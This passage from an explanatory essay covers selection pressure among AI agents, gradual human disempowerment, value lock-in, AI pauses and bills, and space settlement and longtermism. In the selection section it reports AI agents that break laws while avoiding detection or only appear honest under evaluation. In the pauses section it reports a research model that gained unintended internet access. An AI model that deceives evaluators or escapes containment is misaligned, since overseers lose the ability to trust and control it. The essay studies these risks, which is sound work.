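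A long chain can still go wrong through small errors. Suppose each of 20 generations has a 99% chance of passing on the intended goals. The chance that the goals survive all 20 is about 82%. If each generation has a 95% chance, it falls to about 36%. These figures assume that no one corrects mistakes. If people or trustworthy machines could find and repair most errors between generations, the chain would be much safer.

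The main advantage makers have over bacteria is therefore probably that they can correct their mistakes, more than that they can specify the right goals at the first attempt. Correction is most useful while machines are still weak enough to retrain and people can still understand what they do. Doing it well also requires stopping to check each generation before building the next, which a developer with rivals close behind may be reluctant to do.

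## Whether a chosen course would survive competition

Even if one developer gives an AI exactly the intended goals, rival developers will build AIs with other goals, and some of those AIs will spread faster than others. If the fastest-spreading AIs end up making most of the decisions, the first developer's choice may hardly matter in the long run.

### How selection would work

Natural selection doesn't require genes. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin to AI:

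1. Individuals differ. Banks, armies and hospitals will want different AI agents and will set them different limits.
2. New individuals resemble earlier ones. Developers usually build a new model by modifying an old one or imitating a rival's.
3. Some variants spread more than others. An agent that makes its owner more money will soon run on more computers.

When all three hold, traits that help an agent spread become more common, whether or not anyone wants them to. Web browsers have evolved this way. Users abandoned Internet Explorer for better browsers such as Chrome, and Microsoft now offers Edge, which is built on the same technology as Chrome.

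That change was good for users, but Hendrycks expects selection among AIs to favour traits that are bad for people. One company might tell its agents never to break the law, while a less careful competitor tells its own not to get caught. The second company's agents can do everything the first company's can, as well as some profitable things that are illegal. Hendrycks calls such behaviour selfish, in a biological sense that requires no bad intentions. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mother ready to mate sooner. Genes that promote this behaviour spread even though the lion knows nothing about them.

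Careless agents could displace careful ones with only a small advantage in how fast they multiply. If they start as 1% of all agents and multiply 10% faster than careful ones each generation, they will make up about half of the total after 48 generations and more than 99% after 100. If they multiply only 1% faster, reaching half takes about 460 generations. That would be thousands of years for humans, but Hendrycks thinks many generations of AIs could eventually fit into minutes.

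The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites to show that selection doesn't depend on biology, describes how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) ÷ w̄ + E(w × Δz) ÷ w̄

- **z** is the trait, for example how strictly an agent obeys the law, and **z̄** is its average.
- **w** is the number of successors that an agent leaves, and **w̄** is the average number.
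- **Cov(w, z)** is the covariance of the two. It is negative if stricter agents tend to leave fewer successors.
- **Δz** is the difference between an agent and its successors, and **E** means the average over all agents.

The covariance term is the effect of selection, and the rest is the effect of changes that occur between one generation and the next.

Bostrom made a similar argument in his 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution*. He worried that minds which spent time on art, humour and friendship would lose out to minds that did only what helped them compete, and that the winners might not even be conscious. He thought only worldwide coordination could reliably prevent this.

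Lewontin's conditions guarantee some selection, but not that it will be strong or favour selfishness. People do much of the selecting, and most customers don't want an AI that deceives them. OpenAI was selecting against deception when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly for that reason. Hendrycks replies that this rewards AIs for appearing honest. Volkswagen similarly sold cars that ran cleanly only during emissions tests.

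Fierce competition can also make people accept dangers they recognise. Hendrycks imagines generals who are certain to lose a war if they hold back their AI weapons while the enemy uses its own. Many would use the weapons even if they saw a 10% chance of losing control of them.

### Losing influence without a takeover

People might lose control even if every AI did what its owner asked. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well today partly because they need people to function. Workers have received about 60% of national income in the United States for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies therefore need people to make things and to buy them. Governments need people to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers, police officers and clerks, any of whom may refuse an order.

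AI could remove these needs one at a time. A company that insisted on human approval for every decision would be slower than its competitors, so it would have to hand over more decisions to AI or shrink. As wages fell, people would have less to spend, and more of the economy would serve other customers. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to keep its citizens productive or content. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live on oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to their people. An automated army would also remove a mistreated population's last resort, which is to revolt.

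Kulveit and colleagues think that having the state tax AI and give people the money would shift the problem instead of solving it, since people would depend on the state for their income while the state no longer depended on them. They distinguish a milder disempowerment, in which people are comfortable but have little say, from a more extreme one, in which people can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI systems make more profitable use of the same resources.

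Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios show society sliding toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. They include many feedback loops that make matters worse and almost none that slow things down. Real people who expected to lose their livelihoods would organise, and some would fight. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a sudden social upheaval before the AI arrives.

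This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but resistance doesn't always succeed. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, so people's best means of resisting would weaken as AI took over their work. If so, they would have a much better chance of changing the course of events early on.

### Exact copies, agreements and patience

One reply to the selection argument is that AIs, unlike animals, can copy their goals exactly. In the Price equation, perfect copying makes Δz zero, so the second part disappears, but the covariance remains. If careless agents leave more copies than careful ones, the careful ones still become rarer. Copying would stop selection only if nearly all AIs were copies of the same system, leaving nothing to select between. Hendrycks describes such a case, in which one trustworthy company sells its AI so cheaply that nobody bothers to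 build another, but he considers it highly improbable.

Agreements can change the covariance. In the example above, careless agents multiply 10% faster, but fines and bans for their owners could outweigh that advantage. Hendrycks gives aviation as a model. American regulators have to approve a new aircraft before an airline can use it, so no manufacturer can get ahead by skipping the tests. Deaths in commercial aviation fell by 95% in 20 years. Countries that distrust each other have also signed treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

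AIs might help with enforcement. Hendrycks suggests that a group of cooperating AIs could restrain any single AI that tried to dominate, much as people band together against a bully. This would fail if one AI became stronger than all the others combined, and it would be disastrous if the group turned against humans.

Agreements to limit competition are easiest to reach when all the competitors dislike competing. For example, two countries in an arms race would usually both prefer to have fewer weapons and spend the money on something else. An agreement is much harder to reach with a rival that wants growth or conquest for its own sake, because there is nothing it would rather do than compete.

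Agents with good values may not need agreements if they can compete on equal terms. Paul Christiano's "strategy-stealing assumption" is that they can, by copying whatever works for their rivals and using the gains for better ends. For example, a charity can invest in the same companies as a selfish investor and spend the returns on its cause.

Patience can even be an advantage. Suppose two funds of equal size both earn 5% a year. The first spends four-fifths of its earnings and grows by 1% a year, while the second spends one-fifth and grows by 4%. After a century, the second fund will be almost 19 times as large as the first. Someone who cares about the distant future has a reason to save as the second fund does.

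But good values can also put an agent at a disadvantage that saving doesn't make up for. An agent that refuses to lie can't copy a strategy that depends on lying. One that protects humans has to defend their fragile bodies, which its rivals can ignore, and one that stops to think about right and wrong may act later than its rivals. Nobody knows how large these handicaps would be, and even a 1% handicap matters if the competition lasts for hundreds of generations. Such handicaps would matter much less if everyone's property became so secure that faster growers could no longer take anything from slower ones.

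### What a singleton could preserve

Competition could also end because one competitor wins or the competitors merge. Bostrom calls the result a singleton, a single decision-making order at the top level of the world that can prevent threats to its position. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI. *What is lock-in?* reports the physicist Jess Riedel's view that if an AGI singleton has stable values, those values are locked in.

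In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue that AGI would make it feasible to keep an institution true to almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

To stay on a chosen course, an institution would have to remember its values. Written constitutions leave a great deal open, and nobody can ask the people who wrote them about cases they didn't foresee. An institution with AGI could store an entire mind that understood what its founders wanted, and wake it whenever a hard case came up. Computers can also correct copying errors by comparing copies. If each copy of a file has a 1% chance of getting a particular digit wrong, a majority vote among three copies gets it wrong about 0.03% of the time, and a vote among five about 0.001%. This works only if the errors are independent, so the institution would keep its copies far enough apart that no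 single earthquake or meteor could destroy them all.

It would also need loyal staff. Human officials have their own ambitions, and they retire and die. None of this has to be true of AI officials, although learning about a changing world might gradually alter what they want. Finnveden and colleagues suggest resetting them often to a version that has passed thorough tests, and having copies of the original version check the ones that have learned more. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the people who wrote the US Constitution and ask them what they meant.

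Finally, it would have to keep out rivals. An institution with overwhelming military and economic power could watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction or a competing institution. This may not require a singleton, since two countries could agree to a treaty and build all their military and police AIs to obey it, provided each could verify what the other had built.

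Past regimes lacked these means. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years before foreign armies destroyed it. Other regimes have fallen to their own soldiers, or changed when new leaders took over. It is unclear how much the ageing of leaders contributed. Finnveden and colleagues cite one argument that succession was the main source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite an analysis which found that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer.

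The argument is about what would be possible, not what people would choose. It also assumes that developers can align roughly human-level AI, given plenty of time and no competitors. Leaving aside encounters with aliens, Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, but they admit that they can't rule out every source of drift. An institution very afraid of drift could forbid new philosophy and technology, though it might then never learn how to survive the death of the Sun.

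Other writers are less sure. Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* calls lock-in one of the weakest parts of its author's case that this century could be the most important ever, and describes his earlier treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy". The genetic code is also a reason for caution, because it hardly changed for three billion years and then people learned to rewrite it.

### How long a lock-in would last

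To last a very long time, an arrangement must have an extremely low yearly risk of being reversed. If that risk is r every year, the chance that the arrangement lasts n years is (1 − r)ⁿ.

| Yearly chance of reversal | Even chance of lasting | Chance of lasting 10,000 years | Chance of lasting a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 years | Almost zero | Almost zero |
| 0.1% | 693 years | 1 in 22,000 | Almost zero |
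| 1 in 100,000 | 69,000 years | 90% | 1 in 22,000 |
| 1 in a million | 693,000 years | 99% | 37% |
| 1 in 10 million | 6.9 million years | 99.9% | 90% |

A government with a 0.1% yearly risk of collapse would be very stable by historical standards, but it would almost certainly be gone in 10,000 years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, its risk would have to be about one in 1.4 million a year. No human institution has lasted long enough to show that its risk is anywhere near that low, so the case for very long lock-in has to rest on arguments about error correction and loyal AIs.

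The risk need not stay constant, however. Suppose it is 0.1% a year in the first century and halves each century after that. The risks then add up to about 0.2 over all time, so the chance that the arrangement never fails is about 82%. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* calls this kind of process "lock-in escape velocity", in which a short period of entrenchment becomes a longer one. A new world government might at first be secure for only a few decades, but it could use them to make itself secure for centuries.

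The risk has to fall quickly enough to leave some chance of lasting indefinitely. If it were half as large in the second century, a third as large in the third and so on, the chance of lasting a million years would be about 38%. The chance of lasting a billion years would be about 19%, and over longer periods it would approach zero.

If the world has a 0.1% chance each year of entering a state it will never leave, it is almost certain to enter one within 10,000 years. Finnveden and colleagues regard this as a strong reason to expect that some features of society will eventually stabilise, but it doesn't show that people alive now will choose which ones.

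Forethought is fairly confident that they will have some influence. MacAskill estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how good the future could be. He expects most of that reduction to come from things other than human extinction or an AI takeover, such as powerful institutions, immortal rulers and the design of new minds. His estimate is a judgement, not a calculation. If he is right, most of the variance would remain for later generations to settle.

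### Permanent mistakes

A method that could preserve good values for a million years could preserve terrible ones just as well. Forethought gives the hypothetical example of Stalin copying his mind, or training an AI to imitate it, and filling the government, police and army with the copies. Death, which has limited the power of every tyrant so far, would then no longer have limited his.

Later tyrants who could design the minds of new citizens could make them approve of the regime. Nobody would rebel, so the tyrants might not need a secret police. An outside observer might see a contented population and find it hard to say who was being wronged.

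Well-meaning people could also do great harm by locking in their values too early. If a world government had permanently fixed its moral views in 1700, slavery might still be legal. People alive now probably have some moral beliefs that their descendants would be ashamed of, but they don't know which. Forethought adds that moral progress may depend on new generations who grow up without their parents' convictions, so parents who could choose their children's values might end that progress without meaning to.

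In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Overcoming Bias), Robin Hanson disputes MacAskill's treatment of value lock-in but shares his wish for more experiments with policies and institutions. An early lock-in would end such experiments.

Avoiding all lock-in is also dangerous, because nothing would then stop selection from eroding what people value. Finnveden and colleagues suggest locking in only a few protections and leaving the rest open. For example, an institution could resist all changes except those that come from democratic votes or moral reflection. It could also permanently ban weapons that might end civilisation without taking a position on how people should live.

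This seems better than either extreme, but it would be difficult to set up. Somebody would have to decide which protections to make permanent and which people, and perhaps which AIs, get to vote. Whoever built the enforcement system might also be tempted to add policies they favour. The danger would grow as fewer people controlled the most capable AI at that point.

### Who could steer now

No singleton exists today. The people with the most direct influence over which AIs come next work at a handful of companies, and one of these, OpenAI, has shown that it can stop temporarily. In August 2026 it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. From 20 September to 1 October it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company's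 frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

These pauses were short. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, it grows by about 7% in 11 days. In terms of Ord's model, a pause by itself mostly changes when things happen. It changes where they lead only if people use the time to correct a machine's goals, tighten their control over it or reach an agreement with rivals. OpenAI used the time to improve its containment. But a company that paused alone for a year might let a less careful one take the lead.

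A government could make all the companies in its country slow down together. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three major proposals that members of the US Congress had put forward by 4 December. None is law, but each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
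- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before they release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm that their models unintentionally do to others. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

Of these measures, the power to limit growth comes closest to steering an intelligence explosion, because the others mainly concern what a company may release or whom it must compensate. A limit that applied to every American developer would remove much of the reward for rushing. But most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months, and if effective compute grew tenfold a year, it would increase about thirtyfold in that time. An American law also would not bind developers in China, so a lasting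 slowdown would probably need a treaty and a way to check that both sides complied.

### Whether anyone could stop it

Sutton, who calls succession to AI inevitable, is among those who think all such efforts are bound to fail. The arguments about selection give this view some support, because they suggest that anyone who holds back will lose ground to someone who doesn't.

Jedlička regards this view as technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that a new technology opens a door, but people decide whether to walk through it. For example, several countries that might have built nuclear weapons didn't, which Hendrycks partly credits to international cooperation. Restraint is harder with AI because it is far more profitable than a bomb and useful to nearly everyone.

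Believing that an outcome is inevitable can also help bring it about. Jedlička gives the standard example of a bank run, in which customers who believe a sound bank will fail all withdraw their money and so cause it to fail. Similarly, a government that thinks nobody can slow AI down has no reason to negotiate, and a company that thinks its rivals will never stop has no reason to stop either.

Calling AI inevitable is convenient for the companies that build it. If nobody can prevent a technology, its makers don't have to justify making it, and laws against it look pointless. Kulveit and colleagues note that these companies already have an incentive to resist some regulation to protect future profits. This is a reason to examine the claim carefully when a company makes it, but it doesn't show that it is false.

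Even if somebody is bound to build machines more capable than people eventually, people may still be able to decide when that happens and what goals the machines are given. OpenAI's pauses and the bills in Congress could affect those decisions, though so far the pauses have lasted days or weeks and the bills have not passed.

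## What is at stake in settling the universe

The fifth premise is that whatever people build may spread to other galaxies, which would make today's decisions about AI matter on a far larger scale. This depends on how far anything can travel, whether anyone could build machines to make the trip, and whether somebody else would settle those galaxies anyway.

### How far anyone could go

Space is expanding, and galaxies move apart like marks on a stretching rubber band, so one twice as far away recedes twice as fast. Gravity holds the Milky Way and 54 neighbouring galaxies together in the Local Group, so those will stay within reach, but the gaps between such groups keep growing. While a probe crosses one part of a gap, the rest gets longer. If the target is far enough away, the remaining distance grows faster than even light can cross it, and the probe never arrives.

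Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that light leaving Earth now could eventually reach galaxies that are currently up to 16.5 billion light years away. About 20 billion galaxies lie within that distance, less than 5% of those in the observable universe.

Slower craft could reach far fewer galaxies. A craft that maintains a tenth of the speed of light gets a tenth as far, and because volume depends on the cube of distance, it could reach only a thousandth as many galaxies, or about 20 million. Below about 0.2% of light speed, it might never escape the Milky Way.

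The limit also moves closer by about one light year every year, which puts about three more galaxies permanently out of reach. But this is only one part in five billion of the total, so even very long delays lose little:

| Delay before setting out | Share of today's reachable galaxies still within reach |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | 99.98% |
| 100 million years | 98% |
| 1 billion years | 80% |
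| 10 billion years | 20% |
| 150 billion years | Only the Local Group |

These figures assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. Measurements fit this assumption but do not rule out alternatives. If the acceleration stopped, there might be no fixed limit on how many galaxies a civilisation could reach. If the acceleration grew strong enough, the expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and even atoms, and a civilisation that delayed could run out of time.

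### Launching probes at every galaxy

The best-known plan for reaching so many galaxies comes from Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*. They assume that people will eventually be able to copy anything that happens in nature, and that machines can automate any task that people can do. Their plan works like this:

1. Robots on Mercury start with one square kilometre of solar panels. They use the power to mine the planet and throw the material into space, where other machines turn it into mirrors that orbit the Sun. The mirrors supply more power, which speeds up the mining. One round of this takes five years, but growth is exponential, so the whole planet is gone after 31 years.
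2. The mirrors power launchers, such as very long magnetic guns, which fire probes straight at every reachable galaxy. Hopping from star to star would only waste time.
3. A probe coasts for millions or billions of years and then brakes with a rocket.
4. The part that arrives is a "replicator", a machine that can copy itself. It lands on something like an asteroid, builds copies, surrounds a star with mirrors and sends probes to the other stars in its new galaxy.

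The braking rocket largely determines the launch speed, because the probe has to carry all the fuel it needs to stop.

| Braking rocket | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Mass at launch | Greatest distance (light years) | Galaxies within reach | Time to power all the launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 4 billion | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 7.6 billion | 762 million | 6 hours |
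| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kilograms | 13 billion | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

The last column assumes that the mirrors deliver a third of the Sun's output and that half of that energy goes into the probes' motion. It also assumes two probes per galaxy, or 40 at the highest speed, where a collision with a speck of dust would do the most damage. The galaxy counts are lower than Ord's partly because a coasting probe loses speed as space expands.

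Hardly any of this technology exists. Nobody has built a machine that can make a complete copy of itself from raw rock, an AI that could run a settlement unaided, a launcher that can fire 35 tonnes at half the speed of light, or equipment that still works after a billion years. The replicator in the table weighs only 30 grams. Armstrong and Sandberg defend this figure by comparing the replicator to an acorn, which weighs about a gram and is in effect a solar-powered machine that builds a large factory for making more acorns. If the replicator weighed 500 tonnes instead, as in a cautious design from 1980, powering the launches would take about 900 to 11,400 years, which is still very short compared with the journey.

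Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency the most vulnerable. They calculate that, at 99% of light speed, about 31 probes must set out towards each of the furthest galaxies for one to arrive. This number grows exponentially with the amount of dust, so ten times as many dangerous particles would raise it to 31 to the tenth power, or hundreds of trillions of probes per galaxy. A fission rocket that stops a 30-gram replicator from half the speed of light weighs about 31 tonnes, but one that stops it from 99% of light speed would have to weigh more than Jupiter.

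The plan is therefore good evidence that no known law of physics forbids settling other galaxies, but weaker evidence that anyone will manage it. Several parts of the plan have substitutes. For example, a probe might brake against a galaxy's magnetic field or carry a shield against dust. Self-copying machines are harder to replace, because without them somebody would have to send a whole industry to each galaxy.

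Machines suit the journey much better than people do. A ship with a human crew, life support and a factory would weigh thousands of tonnes, and its passengers could not survive very high acceleration. The nearest large galaxy, Andromeda, is about 2.5 million light years away. A machine can switch itself off during the trip, which at half the speed of light would take five million years, far longer than the few hundred thousand years Homo sapiens has existed.

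People might still travel as data. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that a gram of diamond, using two kinds of carbon atom as ones and zeros, could store roughly all the world's data and the contents of every brain in Britain. No one knows whether a stored brain could be turned back into a person. Even if it could, machines would have to arrive first and build somewhere for that person to live.

### Why safety outweighs speed

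Stars burn whether or not anyone uses their light, so delay in settling the universe wastes energy that could support people. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates the loss for the Virgo Supercluster alone, a collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way and contains about 10¹³ stars. If each star could support 10¹⁰ people, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at once. If each person lived about a century, more than 10¹³ potential lives would be lost for every second of delay.

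If computers could run human minds, far more lives would be at stake. Bostrom cites an estimate that computers powered by one star could perform 10⁴² operations a second, and he assumes a human brain needs 10¹⁷. One star could then run 10²⁵ minds. Each second of delay in settlement would lose about 10²⁹ lives.

Bostrom concludes that someone who wants as many worthwhile lives as possible should put safety far ahead of speed, although this looks like an argument for developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people can realistically change the date of settlement by years or decades. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, so he reckons that lowering the risk of permanent failure by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

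Ord's figures give a similar answer. If careful preparation raised the chance of successful settlement from 80% to 81%, the expected number of settled galaxies would rise by 1.25%, and the expansion of space would take about 60 million years to cancel that gain. If the chance rose from 10% to 11%, the gain would be 10% and would take more than 400 million years to cancel. If OpenAI's 11-day pause in training delayed settlement by 11 days, the loss would be about a tenth of a galaxy out of 20 billion.

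Delay may also waste less than Bostrom suggests. Ord points out that stars turn less than 0.1% of their mass into light over their whole lives, while matter that spirals into a black hole can release 5.7%. If settlers learned to use that energy, the starlight lost before they arrived would hardly matter.

The ranking depends on caring about people who do not exist yet. Bostrom also considers the view that people have duties only to those who are alive or will exist anyway. On that view, extinction is terrible mainly because it kills people. Slow progress is also terrible, because many people alive now will die of old age before medicine can save them, so speed has to be weighed against safety.

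The wiki entry *Astronomical waste* notes that later writers often use the phrase for the loss if expansion fails altogether. This usage is closer to Bostrom's conclusion than to his title.

### Whether the universe would stay empty

The loss is largest if nobody else would settle these galaxies. Even slow ships could cross the Milky Way in about 100 million years, a hundredth of the galaxy's age, yet nobody has found any trace of visitors. This puzzle is known as the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked over lunch in 1950 where everybody was. The absence is harder to explain if probes could also have come from other galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that a civilisation in any of about 2.6 million galaxies could have reached the Milky Way by now if it had launched probes at half the speed of light two billion years ago.

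One explanation is that intelligent life is extremely rare. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that the time intelligence took to evolve on Earth is within a factor of about two of the Sun's lifetime. Evolution and the burning of stars are different processes, so there is no obvious reason for their timescales to match. Carter proposed that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a star lasts. Almost every planet would then lose its star before intelligence evolved, but anyone who asks the question necessarily lives on one of the exceptions.

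His "hard-steps" model works like a lock-picking contest. Suppose a million burglars each have one hour to open four locks in a row, and each lock takes ten hours on average. Only about four burglars will succeed. They will typically open the locks at fairly even intervals and finish with about 12 minutes left. If each lock took 100 hours on average, far fewer burglars would succeed, but the winners' times would be almost the same, so they cannot tell from their times how hard the locks were.

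On average, the last of n hard steps comes after a fraction n/(n + 1) of the time available. Earth became habitable about 4.2 billion years ago and may stay fit for complex life for another billion, which would put the appearance of humans about 81% of the way through, close to the 80% expected for four steps.

Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, turned this into a statistical estimate. They assumed almost no prior knowledge of how long steps such as the origin of life, of complex cells and of intelligence usually take, treating each factor of ten between the time a bacterium needs to divide and 10¹⁰ billion years as equally likely. They then updated on the dates of the steps on Earth, allowing for the fact that observers exist only on planets where every step happened.

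In one three-step version, they began with a 16% probability that a habitable planet's chance of producing intelligence was below one in 10²⁴. The update raised this to about 70%. The observable universe has very roughly 10²⁴ stars, so at such odds humans would probably be alone in it. The dates rule out very easy steps but, as with the burglars, hardly count against extremely difficult ones.

The answer depends heavily on how difficult one initially allows the steps to be. The three-step model leaves even a 10% probability that the chance of intelligence on such a planet exceeds one in ten only if one assumes that no step takes longer than about 40 billion years on average. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think nobody knows enough to assume that. They also acknowledge that some philosophers treat their own existence as evidence for a universe with many observers. That principle would largely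 reverse the result, though it also favours almost any theory with a big enough population.

Mills and colleagues propose an alternative without any hard steps in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*. In their account, each step happened fairly soon after the Earth's surface became suitable for it, and humans are late because the air took billions of years to fill with oxygen. A step that seems to have happened only once may have happened several times. For example, the ancestors of plants acquired the structures that carry out photosynthesis over a billion years ago, and biologists long thought this was unique, until they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had acquired similar structures separately, perhaps 100 million years ago. Only three such species are known, and if they had died out a billion years ago, probably nobody would have known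 about them. The first life to take a step may also have prevented others from taking it, by using up the food or changing the air.

Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted Carter. Andrew Watson, an Earth scientist who defends hard steps, accepts that the planet caused long delays. In *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, he adds these delays to the model and finds that it needs only two or three hard steps. He predicts that telescopes may find planets with air like the early Earth's, but probably none with oxygen-rich air like today's. If astronomers found many oxygen-rich planets with life, Carter's explanation would look much weaker.

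Uncertainty about how common life and intelligence are may remove much of the Fermi paradox. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argued that people usually multiply single best guesses for factors such as the chance of life and the chance of intelligence, which hides how uncertain each guess is. Suppose that nine factors each have a value somewhere between 0 and 0.2. Using the average, 0.1, for all nine gives one civilisation per billion stars, or about 100 in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, so an empty galaxy seems almost impossible. But if we draw the nine values at random many times, about 21% of the galaxies are empty, because a few low values are enough to make the product tiny. Using the real range of scientific opinion, Sandberg and his colleagues found a substantial chance that humans are alone in the observable universe, so seeing no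 other civilisations should not be very surprising.

### Expanding aliens

Robin Hanson and three colleagues draw a different conclusion from hard steps in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021). The chance of passing several hard steps rises steeply with time, and small stars can burn for trillions of years. If planets around those stars are habitable, nearly all civilisations should appear far in the future, which would make humans strangely early.

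Hanson's explanation is that any civilisation that evolves independently has to do so early, before others fill the available space. Some civilisations, which he calls "grabby", expand quickly, change everything they reach and prevent new ones from arising there. His team estimates that grabby civilisations already control 40% to 50% of the universe, that each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that humanity's descendants could meet one in 200 million to two billion years.

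On this account, nobody sees such civilisations because they travel almost as fast as the light that would reveal them. As Ord explains, even a civilisation expanding at half the speed of light has already come halfway to Earth when it first becomes visible.

The model assumes that humanity's date is typical among civilisations, which is a lot to infer from one example. There are also other ways to explain the early date. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues infer that something makes planets around small, long-lived stars at least 10,000 times worse for complex life, and climate models may eventually test this. Still, if humans are early, the empty sky is less worrying because, as the forum post *Optimistic resolution of the Fermi paradox* argues, few civilisations would have had time to arise and fail.

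The answers lead to very different stakes:

| If this is true | Without settlers from Earth | What settlers from Earth could affect |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else ever reaches these galaxies | They stay empty | Up to 20 billion galaxies |
| Expanding civilisations are fairly common | Others settle them | Who gets perhaps 100,000 to 30 million galaxies |
| Civilisations are common but something always stops them expanding | They stay empty | Probably little beyond nearby stars |

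If humans are alone, their extinction could leave all the reachable galaxies without any minds, so preventing it matters most in this case. If there are grabby aliens, Earth's share falls to at most about 0.15% of the reachable galaxies, and any that humans lost would just go to someone else. How bad that would be depends on whether the others' lives would be as good. Delay would also lose more galaxies than Ord's table suggests, because rivals would take them much faster than the expansion of space puts them out of reach.

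The last row is the most discouraging for humanity's prospects. Hanson calls whatever prevents dead matter from becoming a galaxy-spanning civilisation the "Great Filter". If humanity has not already passed it, it lies ahead. Machines that replace their makers would be a poor candidate for the filter, because they could also spread across the galaxy, and we would then see them.

### Tiny probabilities and distant effects

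Numbers as large as Bostrom's can outweigh any ordinary consideration. If a second's delay loses 10²⁹ lives, then an action with one chance in 10²⁰ of bringing settlement forward by a second saves a billion lives on average. This seems to imply that people should neglect a famine to pursue almost any far-fetched scheme. Many philosophers think there is a mistake in this reasoning, though they disagree about what it is. Ignoring all very small probabilities is also a problem, because many small risks can add up to a large one.

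The objection is strongest against individuals, because one donor's chance of changing the long-term future is minute. But the staff of a leading AI company, or a government that regulates all such companies, could plausibly change the odds of a catastrophe by a percentage point, which is large enough to take seriously without unusual mathematics.

Large estimates can also mislead because, as Newberry points out in *How many lives does the future hold*, earlier estimates concern how many people could exist, not how many will exist in expectation. If the chance of anyone settling the supercluster is only one in a million, Bostrom's figures fall by a factor of a million. They would still be huge, but the figure for biological people would drop from ten trillion lives a second to ten million.

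Ignorance about distant effects is harder to deal with. A law that slows AI development in one country might prevent a disaster, or it might let a less careful developer elsewhere take the lead. If nobody can tell which is more likely, multiplying by 20 billion galaxies doesn't help, because it increases the possible harm as much as the possible benefit. The size of the universe gives people a reason to act only when they have some evidence about whether the action would help or harm.

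Even an effect in the right direction may not last. The philosopher Christian Tarsney examines this in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*. Longtermism is the view that what people should do depends mainly on effects in the far future. In simplified form, his model gives the expected value of an attempt to save civilisation as

EV = p × ∫ v(t) × e^(−rt) dt

- **p** is the chance that the attempt makes the difference between survival and extinction.
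- **v(t)** is the value per year, at time t, of having a civilisation instead of none.
- **r** is the yearly rate of events that cancel the difference.
- **e^(−rt)** is the chance that no such event has happened by time t.

Two kinds of event can cancel the difference made by saving a civilisation. A later catastrophe might destroy it anyway. Or, if it had not been saved, another civilisation might have taken its place, either because a new intelligent species evolved on Earth or because aliens arrived. Hanson's grabby aliens would raise r by making such a replacement more likely.

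If civilisation stays the same size, v is constant and the integral equals v/r. If it spreads in all directions at a steady speed, the number of settled stars grows with the cube of time. With v(t) = kt³, where k is a constant, the integral is 6k/r⁴. Lowering r from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 makes the first total ten times as large and the second 10,000 times as large. Settlement therefore makes the total much more sensitive to how long influence lasts.

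Tarsney compares spending $1 million on preventing extinction with spending it on public health in poor countries. He deliberately uses cautious figures, including a value for p of about two in 100 trillion. If civilisation expands, preventing extinction is the better use of the money as long as r is below roughly one in 7,000 a year. If civilisation stays on Earth, r has to be far lower for this to be true.

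Nobody knows r, so Tarsney also averages over different possible values, and the optimistic, low ones supply most of the expected value. Suppose r has a 99% chance of being one in 1,000 and a 1% chance of being one in 100,000. Because the total varies with the inverse fourth power of r, the second case is worth 100 million times as much as the first and supplies all but about a millionth of the expected value. Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism looks robust for people who simply maximise expected value. But on some reasonable views of the world, it rests almost entirely on small chances of enormous gains.

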